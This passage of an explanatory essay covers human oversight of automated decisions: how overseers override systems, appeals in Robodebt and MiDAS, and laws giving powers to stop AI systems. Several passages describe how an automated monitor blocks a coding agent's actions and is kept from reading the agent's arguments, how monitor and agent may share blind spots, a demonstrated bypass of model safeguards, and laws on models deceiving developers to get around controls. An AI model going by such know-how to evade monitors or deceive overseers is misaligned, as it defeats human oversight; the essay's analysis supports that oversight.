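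In a second experiment, participants found being able to adjust the model's output by up to two percentile points almost as attractive as being able to adjust it by up to ten. This helps a designer who wants people to accept a good model but worries that they will make it worse with large changes. But it also means that people can be satisfied with a control that hardly does anything. If a wrong suspension needs complete reversal, being able to take two points off the score is close to a pseudo-option, and a designer couldn't detect the problem from the clerks' satisfaction.

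### Why some people override well and others badly

The most important difference is probably whether the person knows something the system doesn't. The call workers in Allegheny County had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. The clerk in the benefits office recognised a hospital's address. A hiring manager also gets extra information from the interview, but an impression of someone's charm may be little help in predicting how long they will stay. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence for this. The judges who did well were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a dramatic recent event.

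Whether a person can catch an error also depends on its type. An attentive person may notice a score calculated from the wrong inputs because it clashes with everything else on the page. But a judge can't tell beforehand that a defendant who looks like a low risk will commit a crime. People are therefore better suited to catching faults than to improving on a working system's average prediction. This is encouraging for anyone building an intervention channel, since its main purpose is to catch faults.

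Feedback helps people learn which of their doubts to trust, but many jobs provide little of it. A judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after release, but can never find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A hiring manager doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have done. The benefits office gets better feedback, because it can usually find out within weeks whether a suspended claim was genuine.

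Incentives can work against good judgement even when people know enough to judge well. A manager who needs someone on the next shift may hire whoever can start first. The pilots had schedules to keep, and the Robodebt staff in Australia had targets to meet. The testers in Anthropic's study had work to finish and would have lost nothing from the dangerous command.

A larger review supports the idea that results depend heavily on whether the person or the system is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the system, but adding a person to a better system tended to make results worse. Most of these experiments measured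 average performance, so they are weaker evidence about rare and serious faults.

Skill can also fade once people rely on a machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, an organisation can't assume that an overseer who was good at catching errors two years ago is still good at it.

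### When the overseer takes the blame

Many governments deal with the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies from around the world. According to a summary by Sterz and colleagues, some of these policies restrict decisions made by machines alone, and others emphasise that people must keep their discretion.

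Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, because the evidence suggests that they often fail to notice an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. Green also argues that the policies make things worse by giving officials an excuse. An agency can justify introducing a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, then hold that person responsible for its mistakes. Sterz and colleagues add that organisations often buy such systems because human experts make too many mistakes, and then appoint the same experts to supervise the systems.

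Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls an overseer in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator nearest to an accident takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly, and doing too little to counter their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking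 for automated driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez could have used the brake, so she had causal power, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for oversight. But the job made it hard to maintain another, self-control. She could reasonably bear some blame for looking at a phone, but Uber had given one person a long, monotonous watching task, and replacing her would not have made the arrangement much safer.

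Defenders of human oversight have several replies to Green. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed rather than negative, since people have caught machines' errors in several studies. The Allegheny County workers studied by De-Arteaga and colleagues are a real-world example. Even if they had failed half the time, they would still have protected some families whom nobody else could have protected, and full automation would give up that protection.

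These replies answer the claim that oversight is useless, but not the complaint about excuses. Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its overseers can do the job, and a democratic body would then have to approve the plan. This is compatible with most of what his critics want, and it would have exposed the weakness in a system like Robodebt early. It takes time and money, though, so a small office might reasonably limit the full procedure to systems that can do serious harm.

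An employer or a court may blame an overseer for a harm that the overseer had no power to prevent. A practical protection is to log what information was on the screen in each case, which controls were available, and how long the overseer had to act. It is much harder to blame an overseer if the log shows that they had 20 seconds and no button to stop the system. The employer can also use the log to work out what to fix.

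### Designing the overseer's job

Since people read plans more carefully than single commands, an organisation should ask them for fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would mean eight requests in every 1,000 actions. Eight is probably too few, because the estimate came from an AI model and some reversible actions also do harm before anybody notices. But someone is much more likely to read eight requests than 1,000.

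A larger decision needs a better summary, because one careless click approves more. Suppose the benefits office's agent has updated 600 claims after changes in rent, and the clerk must approve all the new payments at once. A list of 600 names would help no more than 600 separate requests. The screen should show the total before and after, and the ten biggest increases. If the agent had misread monthly rents as weekly ones, the new total would be much higher, and the clerk would see that in seconds.

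The organisation also has to allow enough time for each case. A clerk who reviews 200 suspensions in a working day of seven and a half hours has two minutes and 15 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the clerk can do 75. The office can hire more clerks, have the software propose fewer suspensions, or have the clerk review the 75 cases in which a mistake would do the most harm. If it does none of these, it shouldn't describe the other 125 as reviewed.

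People also need to know that they won't suffer for using a control. Managers tend to investigate every halt, because halts cost money, and to ignore the times nobody pressed anything. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines do the reverse and follow up every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing the crew. The benefits office could do the same by asking about a few approvals each week as well as about restored payments. A clerk who halts the software for a good reason and turns out to be wrong should face no penalty, because otherwise the next clerk will wait too long to halt it.

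Blajev and Curtis also want airlines to set targets for how often crews follow the go-around policy. This can work, especially once pilots consider the limits realistic, because the policy defines when a go-around is required. A target for overrides in general would be a mistake. If managers told every clerk to reverse 5% of the software's decisions, a clerk with no good reason to disagree would have to do harm by picking cases more or less at random.

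Feedback on past decisions is a better way to improve them. The office could send each clerk a monthly list of the payments they restored and the suspensions they left in place, with what the investigation later found. Clerks need to see both, because a clerk who hears only about restored payments that proved fraudulent will soon stop restoring any. Over time, the office could give more discretion to clerks whose overrides usually turn out well. The results for American judges suggest that people may differ greatly. But a handful of cases per clerk is too few to tell skill from luck.

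When software is good at spotting a danger that people often miss, it should check everything and pass the difficult cases to a person. Blajev and Curtis think that automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the single most effective way to improve pilots' decisions. With these warnings, the pilot still decides what to do but doesn't have to notice the problem unaided.

Claude Code's automated check goes further because it blocks actions itself. The agent can then look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process, which is a fail-safe default. The check sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with a good argument, as it could a human reviewer who reads its reasons.

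How well a handover to a person works depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose that ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, and that the check misses 17% of those and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, the rates Anthropic measured for the earlier version. It would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Someone reviewing all 48 would have far less to read than 10,000 requests, but five out of six would be false alarms, and that person might also start approving them by habit. Claude Code reduces the number further by passing on only repeated blocks. But the user may then never learn of a dangerous attempt that was blocked only once, so the program should keep a record of those too.

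Another method is to have the system pass uncertain cases to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe software that produces a set of answers guaranteed to include the correct one with a chosen probability. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from all the possible answers. The guarantee is an average over many cases similar to those used to set the system up, so it is weakest when something new happens.

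An automated check and the agent it supervises may also fail together. Anthropic's check runs on a model from the same company as the agent, so the two could share a blind spot that neither tests nor users have found. A person who reviews a few randomly chosen actions that the check allowed might find it. Ten a day would be few enough to read properly. The reviewer should be able to see what each action changed and have the authority to halt the agent if one looks wrong.

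## Letting the people affected have a decision corrected

A reviewer who checks a few random cases may find an error that the rest of the office missed, but the person harmed by it has often known about it from the first day. In the benefits office, the woman in hospital knew why she had a second address, while the clerk found out only because the address happened to be familiar. People know things about their own lives that no database contains, and they notice quickly when their money doesn't arrive.

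But the woman can't press the "restore payment" button, and a clerk who doesn't recognise the address has no reason to press it. She could also be mistaken or lying, since people who commit fraud have a reason to blame the software. An appeal therefore has to get her information to someone who can check it and act on it.

### What an appeal needs

An appeal process has to do six things, and organisations often provide only the first few.

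1. It tells people that a machine made the decision and how to dispute it. Otherwise the woman may think that her payment is merely late, or that an official has studied her file and rejected her claim.
2. It gives the reasons and the data. The EDPS wants explanations that let people understand, review and challenge a decision. "Your claim scored 91" doesn't do this, but "we found a second address for you in Mill Road" lets her answer in one sentence.
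3. It leads to a reviewer whom she can reach from a hospital bed and who has the power to reverse the decision.
4. It puts the effect of the decision on hold while the reviewer looks at it.
5. It repairs the harm. She may need the missed payment and also the bank charge for a rent payment that bounced.
6. It corrects the rule, so that other patients at the same hospital don't have to appeal as well.

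Speed matters for the third of these. Australia's independent tribunal can replace a government agency's decision with its own. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that half of the tribunal's cases about Services Australia, the benefits agency, took more than 16 weeks. The tribunal is a valuable check, but someone who needs money this week also needs a reviewer inside the agency who can answer within a day or two.

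### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants had to report their earnings every fortnight because their benefit fell as they earned more. The software took a person's income over a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly between the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method, called income averaging, works only for people with steady earnings.

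Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, giving her A$500 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She now has a debt of A$2,600, although she was paid the correct amount.

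In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment approving the first compensation settlement, Murphy (2021) writes that the system then sent people a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If they didn't explain the difference by the deadline, it treated the averaged figures as correct and sent them a debt notice. Many people who had reported the right figures at the time struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

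Before Robodebt, an officer examined the most suspicious cases and often asked the employer for information. Kyrou (2024), a judge who was then president of the tribunal, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the new process mostly ran online without human involvement. The staff review the EDPS describes therefore can't have covered most cases. The department also assumed the claimant was at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the student's debt to A$2,860.

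The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking their tax refunds or money from their bank accounts.

The debt notice mentioned people's right to a review, and the tribunal could cancel the debt. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the software went on averaging everybody else's income.

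The department therefore had a clear signal that its rule was wrong, but only its lawyers saw it. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, and the department neither challenged them nor mentioned them in later cases. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, asked the department directly about the legal basis for averaging. It avoided the question in a written reply and didn't attend the hearing. In May 2018 somebody in the department advised against challenging another decision, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The head of the department never heard about the adverse decisions.

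Ministers and senior officials could have halted the scheme at any time. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, later concluded that they should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. The tribunal could correct only the case in front of it, but a court could rule on the method itself, and the prospect of such a ruling finally ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case for a claimant, Deanna Amato. A week after it filed its arguments in November 2019, news outlets reported that the department would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Six days later the government conceded that the main parts of the process were unlawful.

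One case achieved what hundreds of tribunal decisions had not, because the government faced a public ruling that it couldn't dismiss as applying to only one claimant. The people affected therefore need a way to reach whoever controls the rule, as well as whoever decides their case.

From July 2020 the government refunded what it had collected without requiring people to appeal first. It paid A$112 million more under the 2021 settlement and agreed to a further A$475 million after the royal commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first individually assessed payments under the new settlement are due in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Some of the harm cannot be repaired, including the many documented cases Beach refers to of people whose deaths were connected with a Robodebt claim.

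### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but it accused people of fraud as well as claiming they had been overpaid. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had cheated.

Claimants described how MiDAS identified fraud in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit in the American federal courts. When a claimant's records didn't match the employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped using. It recorded fraud if the claimant didn't answer within ten days or chose certain answers. It also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so somebody who truthfully reported no income for one week could appear to have lied. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, on top of repaying them,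 so a person who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, it decided many of them without any human check. Some of these cases went back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. The state later reviewed some of the findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency acknowledged that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

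Staff had been involved in about 28,000 other findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the figures don't measure exactly how much the staff helped. Staff probably prevented many errors, but a process whose fraud findings are wrong almost half the time is still indefensible.

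People accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system could appeal, and those who did usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that appeals confirmed the fraud in only 8% of cases. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusation, so they couldn't appeal in time.

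The success rate of appeals is usually a poor estimate of how often a system is wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In Michigan, though, the two rates nearly matched. Fraud was not confirmed in 92% of appeals, and the later review found that 93% of findings were wrong. The agency could have learned from its appeals, long before that review, that nearly all the automated findings were false.

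The agency could have halted MiDAS at any time by requiring a member of staff to confirm each finding. It stopped the fully automated decisions in August 2015. By then claimants had sued in federal court and local journalists were reporting on the accusations. That pressure probably contributed to the decision, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the agency's own doubts. In April 2016 the auditor was still telling the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People seeking damages had to wait until 2022, when Michigan's highest court allowed them to sue the agency and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

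### Whether to hold the decision during an appeal

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia not start or continue collecting a debt while somebody disputes it, unless a law expressly allows this. The drawback is that some people who dispute a debt do owe the money, and they may spend or hide it before the dispute is settled.

Let *q* be the chance that the person appealing is right, *H* the harm of enforcing a wrong decision until the appeal is over, and *F* the loss from not enforcing a correct one during that time. Holding the decision is better if

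*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

If 93% of decisions are wrong, as in the review of MiDAS, enforcing them at once makes sense only if *F* is more than 13 times *H*. If 47.5% are wrong, *F* has to be more than about nine-tenths of *H*.

*F* is usually small for a debt, because the government can collect the money later with interest. For a benefit, *F* can be as large as the payment, since the office may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster. *H* is often larger still, because a family with no savings can lose its home after one month without the payment. The benefits office could pay people who appeal for up to four weeks, which limits *F* and gives its reviewers a deadline. It should estimate *q* from the results of past appeals instead of assuming it is low.

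### Rights to a human review

The best-known right of this kind is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

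Article 22 doesn't describe the human reviewer, but under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the affected person provides. A clerk who can only confirm that the software followed its rules wouldn't qualify.

Organisations used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply if a person made the final choice. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The company said that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective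 protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to. In a 2025 case about another credit-scoring company, the court added that an organisation must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

The ruling matters to any office that buys its scores from a supplier. A decision signed by a clerk still falls under Article 22 if the clerk nearly always follows the score. How closely the clerk must follow it for Article 22 to apply is still open to argument, so an office should record how often its staff depart from the scores and why.

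The United Kingdom has loosened its version of this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by machine without qualifying for one of the three exceptions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Approving a decision without reviewing it therefore doesn't count as involvement, but the act leaves considerable room for dispute over how much review is enough.

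California's privacy regulator has more specific rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. People can generally opt out of these decisions, unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it along with other relevant information and anything the person submits, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer. But the rules bind only businesses, so they wouldn't have helped anyone MiDAS accused.

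Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it replaces an earlier act on AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must describe in plain language what part the technology played, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The person can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

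That right is limited. An organisation owes the review only where it is commercially reasonable, and people can't sue under the act because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A company may decide that reviewing thousands of small refusals costs too much, even though many of them can share one cause. The review must be meaningful, and National Law Review advises companies to designate people who are capable of carrying out such a review. A Colorado company could sensibly use California's three requirements to interpret "meaningful".

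All four laws help a person reach a reviewer. Article 22 and the British act don't require the decision to wait for the review, or the organisation to look for other people with the same problem. A law also can't guarantee that a reviewer with full authority won't defer to the score, which is another case of automation bias. An office can reduce that risk by having the reviewer read the claimant's evidence before seeing the score.

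### People who never appeal

Appeals help only people who can use them. A claimant may not open the letter, understand it or believe that anyone will listen, and people in serious trouble are often the least able to collect documents and meet a deadline. The tribunal charges nothing for most benefit cases, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledges that some people lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek a review.

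The Robodebt figures suggest how large this problem can be. The tribunal's 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. The true appeal rate may be higher, because others may have won an earlier review inside the department or had a tribunal decision that didn't discuss averaging. But even if there were 20 times as many appeals, about 97% of the people affected would not have appealed.

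The two Robodebt settlements offer a better comparison. Murphy expected the first to compensate about 394,000 people, who didn't have to register. The second required people to register by 6 March 2026 or lose their claim (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025), and about 116,000 did. Even if all of them were among the 433,000 people with an unlawful debt, only 27% of that group registered. Some of the others may have felt that the refund and the first payment were enough, but the fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people from whom the government took money, and few people on a low income would knowingly turn that down. One group member objected that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that they had to register this time. Beach approved the settlement anyway, and any leftover compensation money goes back to the government.

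The best reply to this objection is that one successful appeal can help everybody with the same problem, provided that it triggers a search for similar cases. Suppose the benefits office's rule about second addresses wrongly suspends 1,000 hospital patients over a year. If 2% of them appeal and nine in ten of those succeed, 18 people get their money and 982 don't. Now suppose that the third successful appeal on the same ground obliges the office to check every suspension that involved a hospital address. On average, three successes arrive after about 167 wrong suspensions:

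3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 167

The office can then repay all 167 people and correct the rule before it affects the other 833. So a low appeal rate delays the discovery of a faulty rule but needn't prevent it. Slow appeals do more damage. If each appeal takes 16 weeks, the software will wrongly suspend about 300 more people while the office waits for the third result.

For this to work, reviewers have to record why they reversed a decision, using countable categories. Somebody also needs the authority to order the search and change the rule. The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report trends in tribunal outcomes, including settled cases, to their senior executives every quarter. Settlements matter because an agency that expects to lose can pay off one claimant and keep its rule.

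Australia has built part of this into its new Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old one in October 2024. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases, and must publish decisions with important consequences for law or policy. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue decisions that other members generally have to take into account. Kyrou believes these duties and powers would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017, though he concedes the department could have avoided a panel decision by settling.

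In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on another method that the Department of Social Services used to assign income to fortnights. In October the department announced it would review the affected debts using its own reading of the law instead of the tribunal's. The department may be right, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind it in other cases as a court's would. But if it disagrees with the tribunal, it can appeal and have a court settle the question for everyone, as Murphy said the government should have done about averaging.

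A search for similar cases still depends on at least one person appealing. If the software misreads the records of people with no fixed address, and none of them receives the letter, the office will get no appeals and may conclude that its decisions are sound. The office should therefore also check a random sample of suspensions that nobody has disputed. If it finds 12 mistakes in a sample of 100, it can expect about 120 in every 1,000 undisputed suspensions, and the 12 files may show which people are not receiving its letters.

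## Deciding who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Appeals and spot checks can reveal that a system is wrong in hundreds of cases, but somebody must have the authority to stop it. In Robodebt, the tribunal saw that income averaging was unsound but had no power to end it, and the ministers who had that power let it continue. The law, or an office's own rules, should establish who may stop a system before anything goes wrong.

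### Six questions about a stop

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a system: what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies a halt, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. The answers are easy for an escalator, where a button stops the steps and anyone who sees a person caught in them may press it.

Deciding who may order a stop is harder at a refinery, because a badly managed shutdown can cause an explosion. American federal law therefore assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. Other workers have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. This division is sensible where stopping is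 itself dangerous, because any worker can raise a concern but someone who knows the safe shutdown sequence makes the decision.

Some government agencies have more power than others to order a stop. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant; the labour secretary has to ask a court to do it. When going to court is impracticable, the environmental regulator can issue its own order under the Clean Air Act for up to 60 days.

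AI laws mostly don't specify when a stopped system may run again or who is responsible for a mistaken stop. Aviation regulators handle restarts well. The American order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX set no end date. When the regulator lifted it in November 2020, it required airlines to make specific corrections to each aircraft before flying it again. Airlines could therefore resume flights by removing the danger rather than just waiting.

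Wrongful stops have caused more trouble. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced its order with another that had the same effect. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 jobs lost along the Gulf Coast, though the effects of the suspension are hard to separate from those of the disaster.

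The answers to these questions depend on one another. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected danger is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent if it is, *c* the cost of the halt per day and *d* its length in days. The halt is worth ordering if

*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*

Suppose a dangerous system would cause £10 million of harm, and halting it costs £200,000 a day. A five-day halt is worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 10%, but a 25-day halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. An official with weak evidence can therefore justify a short order, and renew it if the evidence gets stronger. Perez recommends emergency orders that give reasons, state the conditions for restarting, and expire soon unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. A short halt is enough only if people use the time to investigate, because otherwise the system restarts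 with the same danger.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for a stop. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education. The European Commission's *Article 14* (official text as of July 2026) requires suppliers, among other things, to enable the people who oversee such a system to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (point (4)(d)). Those people must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state (point (4)(e)).

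The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so software that ranks job applicants may not need the same control as a machine. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, so suppliers have to define one for each system, as the designers of industrial emergency stops do.

The law divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office were in the EU and its fraud software counted as high-risk, the software company would have to provide a way to stop it, and the office would have to assign somebody to use that control.

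Article 26(5) adds that the office itself must suspend its use of the software if it has reason to think the software may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

Perez objects that the deployer decides whether this point has arrived, often with little evidence of its own. The clerks may notice that hospital patients keep losing their payments, but they can't inspect the model, and the supplier wrote the instructions they follow. Perez would give deployers access to the supplier's test records. The duty is still useful as it stands, because "reason to consider" requires much less than proof. An office that had lost a series of appeals on the same ground would struggle to explain why it kept using the system.

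No public authority may press the Article 14 button or order the overseer to press it. National authorities can instead require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and presents a risk, and a recall can include taking the system out of service. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply, and the authority takes its own measures only if the company's response is inadequate. This power can remove a bad product, but it is far too slow for an emergency. If the software wrongly suspended 40 claims a night, it could suspend 840 in those three weeks.

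Article 93 covers general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. The European Commission may request that a provider restrict such a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty to act can also fall on a company that cannot stop the system. Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer is then no longer the provider of that system, even though it may still run the model on its servers. The developer must still give the new provider technical help, mainly with showing that the system meets the rules.

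Article 113 sets the dates from which these duties apply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so guides to the original Act may be out of date. An organisation should take the date for its type of system from the current consolidated text.

### Forty instruments compared

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, including American, European, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese ones. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, which may be a public authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in a means of stopping. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's AI law.

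The other four act on a service or on one customer's use of it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to stop producing and transmitting illegal content, and its 2026 rules on human-like chatbots require them to limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat. Korea's newer AI law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. In California, a company that licenses a generative AI system to customers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-made content.

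The figure of seven in 40 makes stopping powers look rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws about companion chatbots, and counting those as one would give seven in 28. Several others are company policies or voluntary standards, which aren't legally binding. Perez also left out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. In 2023 California's motor vehicle department didn't need a general AI law to suspend the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The survey is good evidence that AI laws seldom deal with stopping AI systems, but weaker evidence that nobody has the power to stop them.

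The table compares the provisions that can halt a system in operation.

| Provision | Who may act | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing the system | When that person thinks it necessary | No public authority may use it |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | When it has reason to consider that there is a risk | The organisation judges for itself |
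| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Companies don't have to build the shutdown function |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer or provider, and state agencies | After a serious incident | The harm may already have happened |
| Vietnam, Article 35 | The state authority for AI | When it finds a risk of serious harm | Covers only older systems, for a limited time |

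Korea's law lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, and a company must obey unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an official could order one from a company that can't carry it out. The newer Korean law funds research into how to build one. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government would work in an emergency, since no agency has the job of preparing for one. Because the power covers only harm to lives or bodies, it probably wouldn't apply to software that wrongly stops people's benefits.

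Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most completely. After a serious incident, the companies must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. If a system was already running when the law took effect, the state can halt it because of a risk alone, before any incident, during a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance. The state may have to wait for an incident before halting a newer system.

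None of the 40 instruments establishes who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence.

Some American states require companies to report AI incidents but give no one the power to respond. California's law on advanced AI and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 cover cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law specifies what the authority should do next or gives it the power to interrupt the model.

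### The June 2026 withdrawal

The United States has no AI law that lets officials halt a running system, but a government order had that effect in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

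The government's authority came from export controls, which are laws about what may leave the country or reach foreigners. The government didn't publish the directive or state its exact legal basis. An executive order on AI from the week before did not provide this authority, since it set up only voluntary early access to new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way round the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic knew the models best but also had the most to lose from a halt. The government may have had good reasons that it couldn't reveal. Neither was well placed to make the final decision, which would have been better left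 to an independent evaluator with access to both sides' evidence.

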